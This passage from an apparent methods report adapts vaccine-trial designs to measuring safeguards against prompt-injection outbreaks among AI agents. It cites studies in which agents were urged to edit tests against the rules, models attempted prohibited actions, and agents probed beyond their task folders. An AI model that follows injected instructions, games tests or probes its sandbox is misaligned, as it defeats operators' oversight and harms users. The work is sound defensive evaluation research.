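Vaccination may give indirect protection at one level of coverage but not at another. *Protection by vaccination of children against typhoid fever* describes a later trial of a newer vaccine in Dhaka, Bangladesh, with 150 clusters of about 1,350 residents each. The researchers vaccinated only children, who made up roughly 30% of all residents. In *The association between vaccine coverage and herd protection*, Zhang, Ahmmed and colleagues (2026) describe the indirect protection from this type of vaccine as negligible, possibly because too few people received it. The contrast with Kolkata is consistent with a threshold between 30% and 60% coverage, but the vaccine, the city and the ages of the recipients also differed. Zhang and colleagues also compared households and schools with different coverage within the Dhaka trial. Coverage was not randomised at that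 level, so households and schools with high coverage may have differed in other ways.

Two-stage randomisation avoids this problem. The operator randomly assigns each group a coverage level, then randomly chooses which agents in the group get the safeguard. To compute Hudgens and Halloran's estimators, the operator calculates each group's compromise rate separately for agents with and without the safeguard, then averages each rate over all groups with the same coverage. At coverage c, the average is Ŷ(1, c) for agents with the safeguard and Ŷ(0, c) for agents without it.

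An example in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) gives half the groups a coverage of one third and the other half two thirds. Invented results for a filter might look like this:

| Coverage | Compromised with the filter | Compromised without it | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 12% | 24% | 20% |
| Two thirds | 6% | 15% | 9% |

- **Direct effect:** Ŷ(0, c) − Ŷ(1, c), which is 12 points at one third and 9 points at two thirds.
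- **Indirect effect:** Ŷ(0, ⅓) − Ŷ(0, ⅔) = 24 − 15 = 9 points.
- **Total effect:** Ŷ(0, ⅓) − Ŷ(1, ⅔) = 24 − 6 = 18 points.
- **Overall effect:** 20 − 9 = 11 points, the difference between the averages for all agents.

The last three describe a rise in coverage from one third to two thirds. To measure the effects of raising coverage from zero, the operator also needs groups in which no agent has the filter.

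Finding a threshold takes more levels. Return to the filter that cuts adoption by 60% in a large group where R is 2. The final-size equation gives the share of agents compromised when an outbreak takes off:

| Coverage | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents compromised | 80% | 64% | 44% | 15% | Outbreaks die out |

R falls below 1 once coverage passes 83%. A trial at only 0%, 50% and 100% would miss this, because its three results would lie close to a straight line, which would suggest that every added filter helps equally and that only full coverage ends outbreaks. To learn whether the last sixth of the filters is worth paying for, an operator needs to test several coverage levels between 50% and 100%.

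Each extra level leaves fewer groups at every other level, which makes the usual large-sample formulas less reliable. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* develops permutation tests for this situation, including tests of how spillover changes across more than two levels. An ordinary reshuffle would require knowing how an unfiltered agent would have fared with its own filter, which can't be worked out from the hypothesis that neighbours' filters make no difference. A conditional test avoids this problem by using only reshuffles that leave the compared agents' own filter status unchanged.

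The four effects also require very different sample sizes. Jiang, Imai and Malani (2020), in *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects*, derive sample sizes for them and treat whole-group and individual randomisation as the two extremes of the two-stage design. In a rough calculation with groups of 20 and ρ = 0.2, if half the agents in each group have the filter, detecting a direct effect that is a fall from 30% to 20% takes only about 24 groups in all, because whatever a group's agents have in common cancels out. Detecting the same fall among unfiltered agents, between groups with no coverage and groups with 80% coverage, takes about 90 groups per arm, because each high-coverage group has only four unfiltered agents. A small two-stage trial can therefore estimate the direct effect precisely but give almost no information about the indirect one.

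Halloran wrote in 2024 that she knew of no two-stage randomised vaccine trial, and Jia and colleagues say that such trials are rarely conducted or justified. Researchers have used the design for other questions. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that randomised villages to a level of coverage and then randomised households within them. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) reports convincing evidence of spillover from a large programme to improve school attendance. Randomising within groups should be easier with agents than with people, because it only requires changing settings and agents cannot decline.

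These analyses commonly assume that only the share of treated neighbours matters, not which ones are treated. That is doubtful for a team in which one agent reads the web and nine work from its notes. An operator can reduce the problem by randomising separately within each role, so that every group at 50% coverage has filters on half its web readers and half its drafters. This is impossible when each team has only one web reader, and the results will then depend heavily on whether that agent has the filter.

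### The Ebola trial that followed the cases

By the time researchers in Guinea were ready to test an Ebola vaccine in 2015, the epidemic was declining, so a trial in fixed districts would probably have seen few cases. *The ring vaccination trial* describes a design that enrols people wherever the disease appears. When a laboratory confirmed a case, a team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, a "ring" of typically about 80 people. After the team closed the list, a random draw assigned the whole ring to vaccination either immediately or 21 days later. Closing the list first stopped anyone from choosing members to suit the assignment.

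The second layer of contacts was essential because the first might already be incubating the virus. For the same reason, the researchers counted only cases that began at least ten days after randomisation. In the first nine days, the immediate rings had 20 cases among eligible people and the delayed rings had 21.

Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, report the later cases from 51 immediate and 47 delayed rings:

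| People compared | Cases, immediate | Cases, delayed | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated at once, against all eligible people in delayed rings | 0 of 2,108 | 16 of 3,075 | 100% (69 to 100) |
| All eligible people | 7 of 3,212 | 16 of 3,075 | 65% (−47 to 91) |
| Everyone in the ring | 10 of 4,513 | 22 of 4,529 | 65% (−44 to 91) |

The headline result of 100% compares people who accepted the vaccine with a group that includes people who would have refused it, so randomisation doesn't guarantee that the two groups were alike. A fairer comparison uses only the people in the delayed rings who consented at the first visit. They had 10 cases. The interval widens slightly, to between 64% and 100%, but the vaccine still clearly protected the people who received it.

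The last row estimates the overall effect of vaccinating a ring, and its interval includes zero effect. Henao-Restrepo and colleagues state that the trial was not large enough to measure effects on whole populations. They had planned for about 190 rings, assuming ρ = 0.05. After an interim analysis, the independent monitoring board recommended ending randomisation, partly because so few new cases were appearing, although the result had not met the threshold set in advance. Even after the trial, ρ was hard to estimate, at 0.035 for the main comparison and 0.14 for the fairer one, largely because a single ring had six cases.

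### Rings around a compromised agent

An operator could use the same design to test a response to a detected compromise:

1. A detector confirms that an agent is compromised, and the operator suspends that agent whatever the draw.
2. Software lists every agent that has read its output since the compromise, and every agent that has read theirs. It then closes the list.
3. A random draw decides whether the agents on the list get the response now or after a fixed delay. The response might hold back their unread messages and restore their memories from a clean copy.
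4. The operator counts new compromises in the whole ring until the delay ends, and counts separately the agents that had already read the poisoned material before the draw.

The delay has to suit the speed of the outbreak. The Guinea team chose 21 days because about 95% of Ebola cases appear within that time after infection. If agents compromise one another every ten minutes, the outbreak may end before anyone approves the random draw. In that case, the operator should generate the random assignments in advance and let software apply the next one as soon as a list closes.

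Rings can also overlap. In Guinea, a secondary case got a new ring only if at least 60% of its contacts were outside earlier rings. If everyone in a company reads the same file, the whole company would form one ring and count as one observation.

Both arms need the same method of detecting failures. In the Guinea trial, the national surveillance system found and confirmed cases independently of the trial team. If the response to a compromise included closer monitoring, the operator would discover more compromises in the rings that received the response first, which could make a useful response look harmful.

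A ring trial measures what a response achieves after detection. It can't measure the benefit of having a safeguard in place beforehand, and it provides no information about outbreaks that nobody notices. Even in Guinea, the team formed no ring around 59% of the cases that occurred during the trial, mostly because those cases came early, when many staff were still in training.

### Leaving some groups to wait

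National and international concerns about leaving people unprotected ruled out a placebo in Guinea, so every ring got the vaccine, some after a deliberate delay. In *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure*, a meeting report, the vaccine consultant Phil Krause explains that it would be unethical to deliberately delay giving people a licensed vaccine. The delay in Guinea was acceptable because no licensed vaccine existed.

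By the same reasoning, an operator with good evidence that a safeguard works shouldn't withhold it to get a neater estimate. The operator can still randomise between two plausible safeguards, or add a new one to the existing protection in half the groups. Customers can consent to such a trial, but the people whose data their agents handle usually can't, which is a reason to agree in advance on when to stop. Stopping early can leave some effects uncertain, as in the Ebola trial, where the result was clear for vaccinated people but unclear for whole rings.

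The ethical problem is smaller when an operator can't install a safeguard everywhere at once, because some groups have to wait anyway. If the order is random, the waiting groups provide a fair comparison. With 120 groups and 20 starting each month, the operator can compare 20 groups with 100 in the first month and 60 with 60 in the third. Each comparison should use data from a single month, because models, attacks and workloads change over time. If the groups are not fully separate, the waiting groups will benefit from the protection of the others, and the measured effect will shrink as the rollout proceeds.

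Once every group has the safeguard, no unprotected groups remain to show whether it still works. Halloran describes a partial solution from vaccine research. When the placebo group gets the vaccine, researchers use the efficacy measured earlier to estimate how many cases that group would have had without it. Comparing that estimate with cases among the people vaccinated first shows whether protection has faded. The method assumes that a new dose works equally well whenever someone gets it. This is doubtful for a filter, because an attacker who finds a way around it defeats old and new installations at the same time. To detect that, the operator would need to keep a few groups without the filter or regularly test it against new attacks in a sandbox.

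A trial of influenza vaccine in 20 villages in Senegal shows how much such changes can matter. Halloran reports that total effectiveness among vaccinated children was 53% in the second year, when the vaccine matched the circulating strains. In the third year, when most of the virus was of a type the vaccine didn't match, the estimate was −15%, with an interval from −81% to 28%. A trial of an agent safeguard over a few months would likewise measure protection against the attacks of those months.

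### When outbreaks are rare

If 2% of groups have an outbreak during a trial and the safeguard halves that rate, detecting the difference takes about 2,300 groups per arm. Few operators have that many separate customers with comparable agents.

Ring assignment helps because the groups it includes are ones where a failure has already appeared. Ebola infected about 0.13% of the population of the three worst-affected countries, but 0.9% of the people in the Guinea trial's rings. Evaluators can also count something more common than harm, such as agents that adopt an injected instruction but fail to carry it out. This works only for safeguards that prevent harm by preventing adoption, so it doesn't work for limits on permissions.

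With the customers' permission, an operator can also plant a harmless instruction in every group, such as a request to add a meaningless code word to everything an agent writes and to pass the request on. The instruction should expire on a fixed date, and the operator needs a way to remove it from every file and memory. Every group then faces an attack at a known time, so the trial needs far fewer groups. However, agents may be less suspicious of a pointless code word than of a request to send money. Planting several instructions that differ in wording and apparent purpose would show how much the result depends on which instruction is planted.

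## What can be done when agents cannot be split into separate groups?

Group trials need groups that have little contact with one another, and many deployments have no such groups. If every agent in a company searches the same drive, some chain of reading and writing connects almost any two of them. The same is true of an open platform such as Moltbook. The evaluator then has to either randomise within one connected network and track which agents were exposed to what, or compare the whole network with itself at different times.

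### Sorting agents by exposure

In a connected network, an agent's outcome could depend on every other agent's filter. In *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, Aronow and Samii make this manageable with an exposure mapping, a rule that reduces the whole assignment to a few exposure conditions. Their simplest rule looks only at an agent and its neighbours, which for a filter would be the agents whose output it reads. It gives four conditions:

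- The agent and at least one neighbour have the filter.
- Only the agent has it.
- Only one or more neighbours have it.
- Neither the agent nor any neighbour has it.

Comparing unfiltered agents that have a filtered neighbour with those that have none shows the effect of neighbours' filters. Comparing plain averages would be misleading, though, because an agent that reads from many others is more likely to have a filtered neighbour and is probably also at greater risk.

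Suppose a coin flip decides whether each agent gets a useless filter. Half the agents read from one other agent and have a 10% risk of compromise, and half read from four and have a 40% risk. Unfiltered agents that read from no filtered agents mostly read from just one agent, and 13% of them are compromised. Unfiltered agents that read from at least one filtered agent mostly read from four, and 30% of them are compromised. The useless filter therefore seems to more than double the risk for unfiltered agents that read from a filtered one.

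Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. A heavy reader lands in the last condition only if five coins come up tails, a chance of 1/32, so the evaluator counts it 32 times when it does. A light reader needs two tails and counts four times. After weighting, both conditions average 25%, which is the true risk. In general, if Yᵢ is agent i's outcome, πᵢ(d) is its chance of landing in condition d, and N is the number of agents:

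Estimated average under d = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ(d), summed over the agents that landed in d

An agent that appears with probability π and has weight 1/π counts once on average, so this estimate (the Horvitz-Thompson estimator) is unbiased. The operator's coin flips determine these probabilities. If the network makes them hard to calculate, the evaluator can estimate them by simulating the coin flips thousands of times and counting how often each agent appears.

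Aronow and Samii tested the method on real friendship networks from American schools, with a simulated treatment. Having a treated friend raised a student's number of after-school activities by roughly 0.5. The plain comparison overstated this effect by 0.42, and its 95% intervals excluded the true effect in all 500 simulated experiments. The weighted estimate had no visible bias.

They also analysed a real trial, in which 28 of 56 schools hosted a programme against conflict between students, and half of the eligible students in those schools took part. The outcome was whether a student wore the programme's wristband, which practically no eligible student did in the other 28 schools. Compared with eligible students in those other schools, participants were about 30 percentage points more likely to wear it, non-participants with a participating friend were 15 points more likely, and non-participants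 without one were 6 points more likely (interval −7 to 18). The 15 points include any school-wide change, so the part due to the friend may be nearer 10. An evaluator facing a single network would also lack the 56 separate schools that this trial had.

### Too few agents in the right surroundings

To estimate the effect of full adoption, the evaluator needs agents whose surroundings already resemble full adoption. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) calls such agents network exposed. The simplest criterion is that the agent and all its neighbours have the filter. If a separate coin flip decides whether each agent gets the filter, an agent with four neighbours meets this criterion with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. Only about 31 agents in 1,000 qualify, and each is weighted by 32 in the estimate, so a few agents can determine the result. With ten neighbours, the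 probability is 1 in 2,048, and a network of 1,000 agents will often contain no qualifying agent.

The evaluator can usually reduce the estimate's variance by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This version, called the Hájek estimator, is slightly biased. In the school simulation, it reduced the standard deviation of the estimate for one of the effects from 0.10 to 0.07.

Another remedy is to relax the criterion. Requiring only three of four neighbours to be filtered raises the probability from 1/32 to 5/32, but introduces bias because the fourth neighbour may still pass on a failure. *Data-adaptive exposure thresholds for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator of the Average Treatment Effect* (2024) proposes choosing the threshold that minimises the mean squared error (variance plus squared bias), using the data to estimate how quickly bias and variance change as the threshold moves.

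### One coin per neighbourhood

Randomising clusters of agents instead of individual agents helps more. Ugander and colleagues divide the network into clusters of closely connected agents and flip one coin per cluster. An agent's probability of full exposure is then 1/2 raised to the number of clusters that contain the agent or a neighbour. For an agent with four neighbours, this is 1/2 if all five share a cluster and 1/4 if they fall into two clusters, compared with 1/32 if each agent is randomised separately.

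Graph cluster randomisation divides the network into clusters of agents and randomly assigns each cluster to run with or without the safeguard. Unlike the groups in a group trial, the clusters are still connected, so some links cross the boundaries wherever the evaluator draws them. With larger clusters, fewer links cross the boundaries, but there are fewer clusters to randomise.

A rough example has 1,000 agents and a safeguard that only stops onward spread. An agent's risk therefore falls in proportion to the share of its reading that comes from agents with the safeguard. Full adoption would lower the compromise rate by 20 percentage points. Compromise rates vary between clusters with a standard deviation of 15 points, whatever the cluster size, and the evaluator simply compares clusters with and without the safeguard.

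| Clusters | Share of links cut | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 5 agents | 60% | 8 points | 2.1 | 12.2 |
| 50 of 20 agents | 30% | 14 points | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 10 of 100 agents | 10% | 18 points | 9.5 | 9.7 |

The middle option is best here. The first gives a precise but badly wrong answer, which is arguably worse than its typical error suggests, because the evaluator couldn't tell from the data that the answer was wrong.

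Counting only fully exposed agents, with weights, removes the bias if influence stops at the neighbours, but cluster size still affects the variance. Ugander and colleagues calculated that, on a ring where each unit has two neighbours, assigning units in blocks of three gives about 36% less variance than flipping a coin for each unit. Blocks of ten give almost no advantage, and blocks of 20 give 63% more variance. Clustering helps much more when units have many neighbours, because the variance can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours under individual coin flips but only linearly with suitable clusters. The linear growth holds as long as each extra hop multiplies the number of units within reach by no more than a fixed factor.

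Agent systems can easily break that condition. Suppose every agent reads the output of one coordinator. If the coordinator has the filter, every agent has a filtered neighbour, and if it doesn't, no agent is fully exposed to filtering. The coordinator's random assignment therefore determines which side of the comparison the trial can observe. The evaluator can instead fix whether the coordinator has the filter and estimate what the other agents' filters add, but the result holds only for that coordinator setting.

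### Spread over several hops

A mapping that includes only neighbours suits effects that travel one step, but an injected instruction can travel many. For example, agents might form a line in which each reads the one before it. A failure starts at one end and passes each link with probability 0.9, or 0.45 if the reader has a filter. The fourth reader has a 66% risk when nobody has a filter and a 4% risk when everyone does, so full adoption lowers its risk by 62 points. An experiment might instead assign filters by coin flip and compare only cases where this reader and its immediate source both have filters with cases where neither does. The risks are then 9% and 37%, so the estimated effect is 28 points, less than half the effect of full adoption. This gap remains even with perfect weights and unlimited data, because the two readers further up the line have filters half the time in both conditions.

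The 28-point estimate is still meaningful. Aronow and Samii show that when the mapping is wrong, the estimate averages over all the assignments that the design could have produced with the same exposure. Here, that average is the effect of protecting a neighbourhood while everyone else stays at 50% coverage. This may interest a team deciding for itself, but a company considering full adoption needs the 62-point figure.

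Stricter exposure criteria reduce the bias, but soon too few agents meet them. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each agent gets a filter, and an agent has four neighbours who each have three further neighbours. The chance that the agent and everyone within two hops, 17 agents in all, have filters is about 1 in 131,000. Ugander and colleagues define a criterion under which an agent's whole connected component must have the treatment. In a single connected network, that component includes every agent, so no comparison is possible. Assigning filters by cluster helps only if the clusters are about as wide as the outbreaks.

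The evaluator can instead stop measuring early and count only first-generation compromises, which a neighbours-only mapping handles well. This measures how well the safeguard protects an agent in contact with a compromised one, so predicting the outbreak also requires a model of spread. When R is far below 1, few chains get past the first hop anyway, so the neighbours-only mapping may be good enough.

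*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) provides some evidence on how much a wrong mapping matters. Its "guardrail" is a limit on how much harm a decision may do to a chosen subgroup, not an AI safeguard. In the main example, a ride-hailing company chooses zones in which to offer drivers bonuses, without drawing too many drivers away from zones where passengers already wait longest. The method learns from past rounds in which each zone got the bonus at random. It assumes that the outcome in a zone depends only on whether that zone has a bonus and what share of neighbouring zones have one, and it adds a margin for the bias from pooling similar exposures. If no option is provably safe enough, it keeps things as they are.

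When the mapping was right, the method's 95% safety bounds held about 98% of the time with six months of simulated data. When a quarter of the spillover came from zones two hops away, the bounds held only 80% of the time. More data made the decisions worse because the sampling margin shrank while the bias stayed the same. In one set of simulations with about two years of data, the method chose an unsafe option in 14% of attempts, against a target of at most 5%.

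Kim and colleagues also simulated epidemics in networks of 200 units. Immunising some units moved the initial cases towards the rest, like attackers who turn to unprotected agents. The guardrail was a limit on infections in a vulnerable group. The method abstained in 93% of attempts after 300 rounds of data, and still in 67% after 6,000. With 300 or 1,500 rounds, 2.4% of the options it chose broke the limit, compared with 20.5% for a rule that relied on the point estimates. Abstaining looks like the right behaviour when spread goes beyond the mapping, but an operator would need thousands of independent rounds and would usually learn only that the data can't support a choice.

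They also offer a check that evaluators of agents could use. If the mapping is right, agents with the same exposure should fare equally well whatever happens two hops away, so the evaluator tests whether the remaining variation in their outcomes is related to coverage at that distance. The check detected the two-hop spillover in 55% of simulations. It missed a case in which some neighbours mattered more than others, so passing it is only weak evidence that the mapping is right.

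### When the links are unknown

These methods all require a map of who reads whom. On an open platform, the evaluator may not have one, or even know which accounts are AI agents. In *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) try to do without both, using only a probability that each account is human, for example from a classifier. They sort accounts into batches that differ in the expected share of humans and in how often members received the treatment. They then fit an equation for how average outcomes change from round to round, and use it to project what would happen to humans if everyone or no one received the treatment.

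The method was tested on a simulated dating forum with 200 users, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half were told to behave like optimistic humans and half like cynical bots. The treatment was a promoted success story, and the outcome was how many of four discussion threads a user reacted to. The story raised this number by 0.505 among the simulated humans and lowered it by 0.418 among the bots, for an average effect of only 0.043. With a fairly accurate classifier, the method's estimates for the simulated humans were off by 0.037 on average, while the standard methods found almost no effect.

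This cancellation is a concern when testing safeguards on a mixed population, because a warning that helps agents on one model and confuses agents on another could look useless on average. The method is less suited to outbreaks. It assumes that influence is spread over many weak links, and that the population's average outcome in the previous round captures the relevant history. The first assumption fails if a few agents cause most transmissions, and the equation doesn't account for an outbreak slowing as it runs out of uninfected agents.

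### Switching the whole system on and off

When agents can't be split into separate groups, the evaluator can use a switchback experiment, in which every agent has the safeguard during some blocks of time and none has it during others, in random order. Agents with the safeguard never work beside agents without it, which avoids the dilution and reversals caused by mixing them. The evaluator also doesn't need a map of the network. The comparison estimates the overall effect of full adoption, but not the direct or indirect effect.

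Spread through time takes the place of spread between groups. An agent compromised on Monday without the filter may still be compromised on Tuesday with it, which statisticians call carryover. Say that 30% of agents are compromised in the long run without the filter and 10% with it, and that after each switch the gap to the new level shrinks to 37% of its size every eight hours. If a coin decides each block, the average measured differences are:

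| Block length | Blocks in 12 weeks | Measured difference (true value 20 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 252 | 7.4 points |
| 1 day | 84 | 13.7 points |
| 1 week | 12 | 19.0 points |

Long blocks reduce carryover but leave few observations. A compromise is to ignore the start of each block. Dropping the first 16 hours of each day raises the one-day figure from 13.7 to 18.3 points but discards two thirds of the data.

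*Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (Jia, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) combines time blocks with clusters. At the start of each time block, the researchers divide the network into clusters and flip a coin to decide each cluster's treatment. They use an observation only if the unit and all its neighbours have had the same treatment for the last r periods, and weight it by the inverse of the probability of that happening. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they prove that the bias is at most exp(−r/t), where t measures how long the past matters. If t is eight hours, requiring 37 hours of the same treatment keeps the bias below one percentage point.

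The proof assumes rapid mixing, which means that any two starting points become more alike by at least a fixed factor each period. It also allows links to change over time, but not because of the treatment. A quarantine rule breaks that condition because it is designed to change who reads whom. In the formal model, a unit's next state depends on its own state and its neighbours' treatments. Contagion depends on whether the neighbours are infected, so the guarantee does not cover it.

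A persistent infection can completely hide a safeguard's effect in a switchback. Suppose an attack has R = 2, agents never recover, and a filter blocks every new adoption but cleans nothing. Once an outbreak takes off in a block without the filter, it compromises about 80% of agents, and they stay compromised in every later block. The share of compromised agents is then the same with and without the filter, so a perfect filter appears to do nothing. Rapid mixing fails here because the starting state never stops mattering. A clean system stays clean until a seed arrives, but one poisoned file in a shared folder can start a new outbreak at any time. The safeguard's effects can also carry over if it permanently cleans files, because later blocks without it will benefit.

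The natural remedy is to reset the system between blocks. The operator would stop all agents, let pending operations finish, restore every memory, instruction file and shared folder from a clean copy, and replace any credentials an agent could have passed on. To check the reset, the operator can plant marked sentences in memories and files beforehand, as in the test for contact between groups, and search for them afterwards. This search would miss any copy that an agent left on an outside website.

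With a reliable reset, each block becomes a separate run and carryover is no longer a problem, but three difficulties remain. Employees will object to losing a week of their assistants' memory. Regular resets are themselves a safeguard, so the trial measures only what the filter adds to them, and an outbreak that takes a month to build up will not appear in weekly blocks. An attacker who notices when the filter is off can wait until then to attack, which makes the filter look better than it is. These points follow from how agents store information. Nobody seems to have run a switchback of this kind on a network of AI agents, so how well resets would work in practice is unknown.

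### Randomising within one agent's run

Some safeguards act at particular moments. For example, a reviewer may check an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise at those moments. Each time an agent proposes a tool call, they choose at random whether a stronger model reviews it or it goes ahead without review. One run can contain dozens of these random choices. The design comes from micro-randomised trials, which researchers developed to test health interventions that adapt to a person's situation.

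A review can change everything the agent does afterwards, so its effect depends on what happens at later decisions. Sawarni and colleagues define three effects:

- **Blip with randomised continuation:** the effect of a review now, when coins still decide about later reviews.
- **Blip with no-treatment continuation:** the effect of a review now, when no reviews follow.
- **Policy gain:** the effect of reviewing every call of a certain type, compared with never reviewing anything.

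The three effects can differ a lot. Suppose 10% of runs contain an error that appears in two successive calls, and reviewing either call fixes it. Reviewing the first call with no later review prevents failure in 10% of runs. If a coin flip decides whether the second call is reviewed, reviewing the first prevents failure in only 5% of runs, because the second review would have caught half of the errors anyway. Reviewing both calls prevents failure in 10% of runs, but adding the effects of reviewing each call alone would overstate this as 20%.

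The coin flips alone are enough to estimate the first effect. Estimating the other two also requires a model of how the effect of a review depends on what has happened so far, and their intervals are valid only if that model is right. In a simulated customer-service task, Sawarni and colleagues checked the model by running each of nine review policies 456 times. For eight of the nine, the measured gain fell inside the interval predicted from the randomised runs.

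One of their experiments is directly relevant to injected instructions. An agent running Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six attempts at a coding problem. After each of the first five failures, a coin flip determined whether it received a neutral note or a message urging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. The message raised the violation rate by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure (interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 points after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9). This is at most suggestive evidence that the effect grows with repeated failure, because the intervals overlap and only runs that kept failing reached the fifth message. But if susceptibility does rise as failures accumulate, a challenge that presents the poisoned text only at the start will underestimate it.

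Sawarni and colleagues assume that runs don't affect one another, so their analysis would be wrong in several ways if agents interacted. If a review stops an agent from writing a false figure into a shared report, the agents that read the report benefit, but the analysis counts only the first agent's own result. Those readers benefit even if their own calls went unreviewed, which dilutes the comparison. The resulting estimate is roughly a direct effect at 50% coverage. The intervals would also be too narrow, because they treat completed runs as independent.

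An evaluator can fix this by treating the whole connected system as one long run, which counts as a single observation. The coin flips then apply to decisions by all the agents, and the outcome is the total number of compromises. The evaluator can still use the flips to identify the effect of one more review when later reviews stay random. The other two effects become much harder to estimate because the model has to account for every agent's history.

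### Matching the design to the spread

If an operator can copy the system into a sandbox, they can avoid most of these assumptions by running whole copies with and without the safeguard. For live systems, the choice of method depends mainly on how far a failure spreads and how long it lasts.

| Design | Spread it tolerates | Effect it identifies | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure mapping with one coin per agent | One hop along known links | Effects of an agent's own safeguard and of its neighbours' safeguards | Hardly any agents reach full exposure when they have many neighbours |
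| Graph cluster randomisation | Short chains that mostly stay inside a cluster | Full adoption compared with none | Cut links cause bias, and large clusters leave few coins |
| Model of average outcomes (Overman and colleagues) | Many weak influences over unknown links | Full adoption compared with none, for one type of participant | A few strong spreaders, or an outbreak that runs out of clean agents |
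| Switchback without a reset | Any spread between agents whose effects fade well within a block | Full adoption compared with none | Poisoned memories and files carry over into later blocks |
| Switchback with a verified reset | Any spread inside the system that runs its course within a block | Full adoption compared with none, starting from a clean system | Copies that the reset misses, and outbreaks too slow to appear |
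| Random intervention points within a run | None between runs | A review at a given decision, or a review policy, for that run's own result | Shared files and messages connect the runs |

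## What can be learned from deployments without randomisation?

Most operators install a safeguard everywhere at once and keep no comparison group. They can later judge whether it helped only from records of ordinary use, such as published incident reports, counts from their own monitoring, and logs of what each agent read and did.

### Incident registries

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogue 487 attacks, failures and demonstrations involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They state that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates or how well controls work.

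A registry lists failures but not the total number of attacks, so it can't be used to calculate how often a safeguard fails. Suppose product A faces 10,000 attacks and stops 9,900, while product B faces 50 and stops 10. A complete registry would list 100 failures for A and 40 for B, although A's safeguard fails 1% of the time and B's fails 80% of the time. Kumar and colleagues point out that the public seldom hears about controls that work. For 390 of their 487 records, the sources don't show how the controls performed.

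Bouke's *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in reports of 22 incidents, mostly documented by developers and official bodies. The reports omit how many out-of-scope attempts came before the successful one and how many the environment blocked. Blocked attempts can be common. In one test condition of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%.

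Selective disclosure distorts comparisons within the registry too. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 54% of records for fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants, but most of the assistant records are researchers' reports. Among attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, the shares are close, at 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents and 6 of 7 for assistants.

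Several reports may also describe one outbreak. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates. They give a whole campaign one record, however many victims it has, so an attack by 700 agents has the same weight as one deleted database. This suits an evaluator who counts seeds, but it hides the benefit of a safeguard that keeps outbreaks small. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether to count repeats as one incident or many. Recording one identifier per outbreak, along with the number of agents affected, would let evaluators both count seeds and compare the sizes of outbreaks.

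The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a public test of prompt injection, involve an attacker, while the registry contains 92 failures without one. (Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could influence what they collect.)

### A denominator that works

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, identify three quantities that a raw incident count combines: the risk per use, the amount of use, and the chance that anyone reports an incident. If use triples, the risk per use halves and the chance of reporting doubles, the count triples even though the technology has become safer.

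Self-driving cars in California are a rare case where outsiders can separate the first two. Companies testing there must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, and they face penalties if they don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with incidents collected from the media. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated (0.12). When they used each series to classify the level of risk in each month, the classifications agreed 15% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance.

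Media-reported incidents stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growing use, rather than growing risk, explains the incidents. The decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the data are stronger evidence that incident counts should be adjusted for miles driven than that the cars became safer.

For injected instructions, a comparable denominator would be the number of outside documents, or preferably poisoned documents, that agents read. Incidents and documents must come from the same agents over the same period. A measure of popularity is a weak substitute. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the stars users give software on GitHub, and they acknowledge that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

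Even a simple denominator can make an incident report informative. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among these 198. If the agents discussed 100 tasks, for example, they discussed 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and 7 of the other 700 (1%). Bouke calculates that the ratio of these two rates is 47, and it is the same however many tasks the agents discussed. This is a strong association, though unsolved tasks may also differ in other ways, such as taking longer.

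### Following a cohort of agents

In a cohort study, researchers enrol a defined group and follow everyone in it, whether or not anything goes wrong. This supplies the denominator needed to calculate how often failures occur, which a registry lacks. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) followed 200 agents built on nine models as each worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. The study recorded curiosity when an agent opened a file in its task folder that it had been told it didn't need. The outcome was probing, which included looking outside the folder, inspecting the machine and attempting actions the environment blocked.

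Agents probed in 641 of the 3,600 tasks (18%). The odds of probing (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 1.96 times as high when the agent had been curious earlier in the task (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). This estimate adjusts for the model, the task and how far the agent had got, with standard errors clustered by agent.

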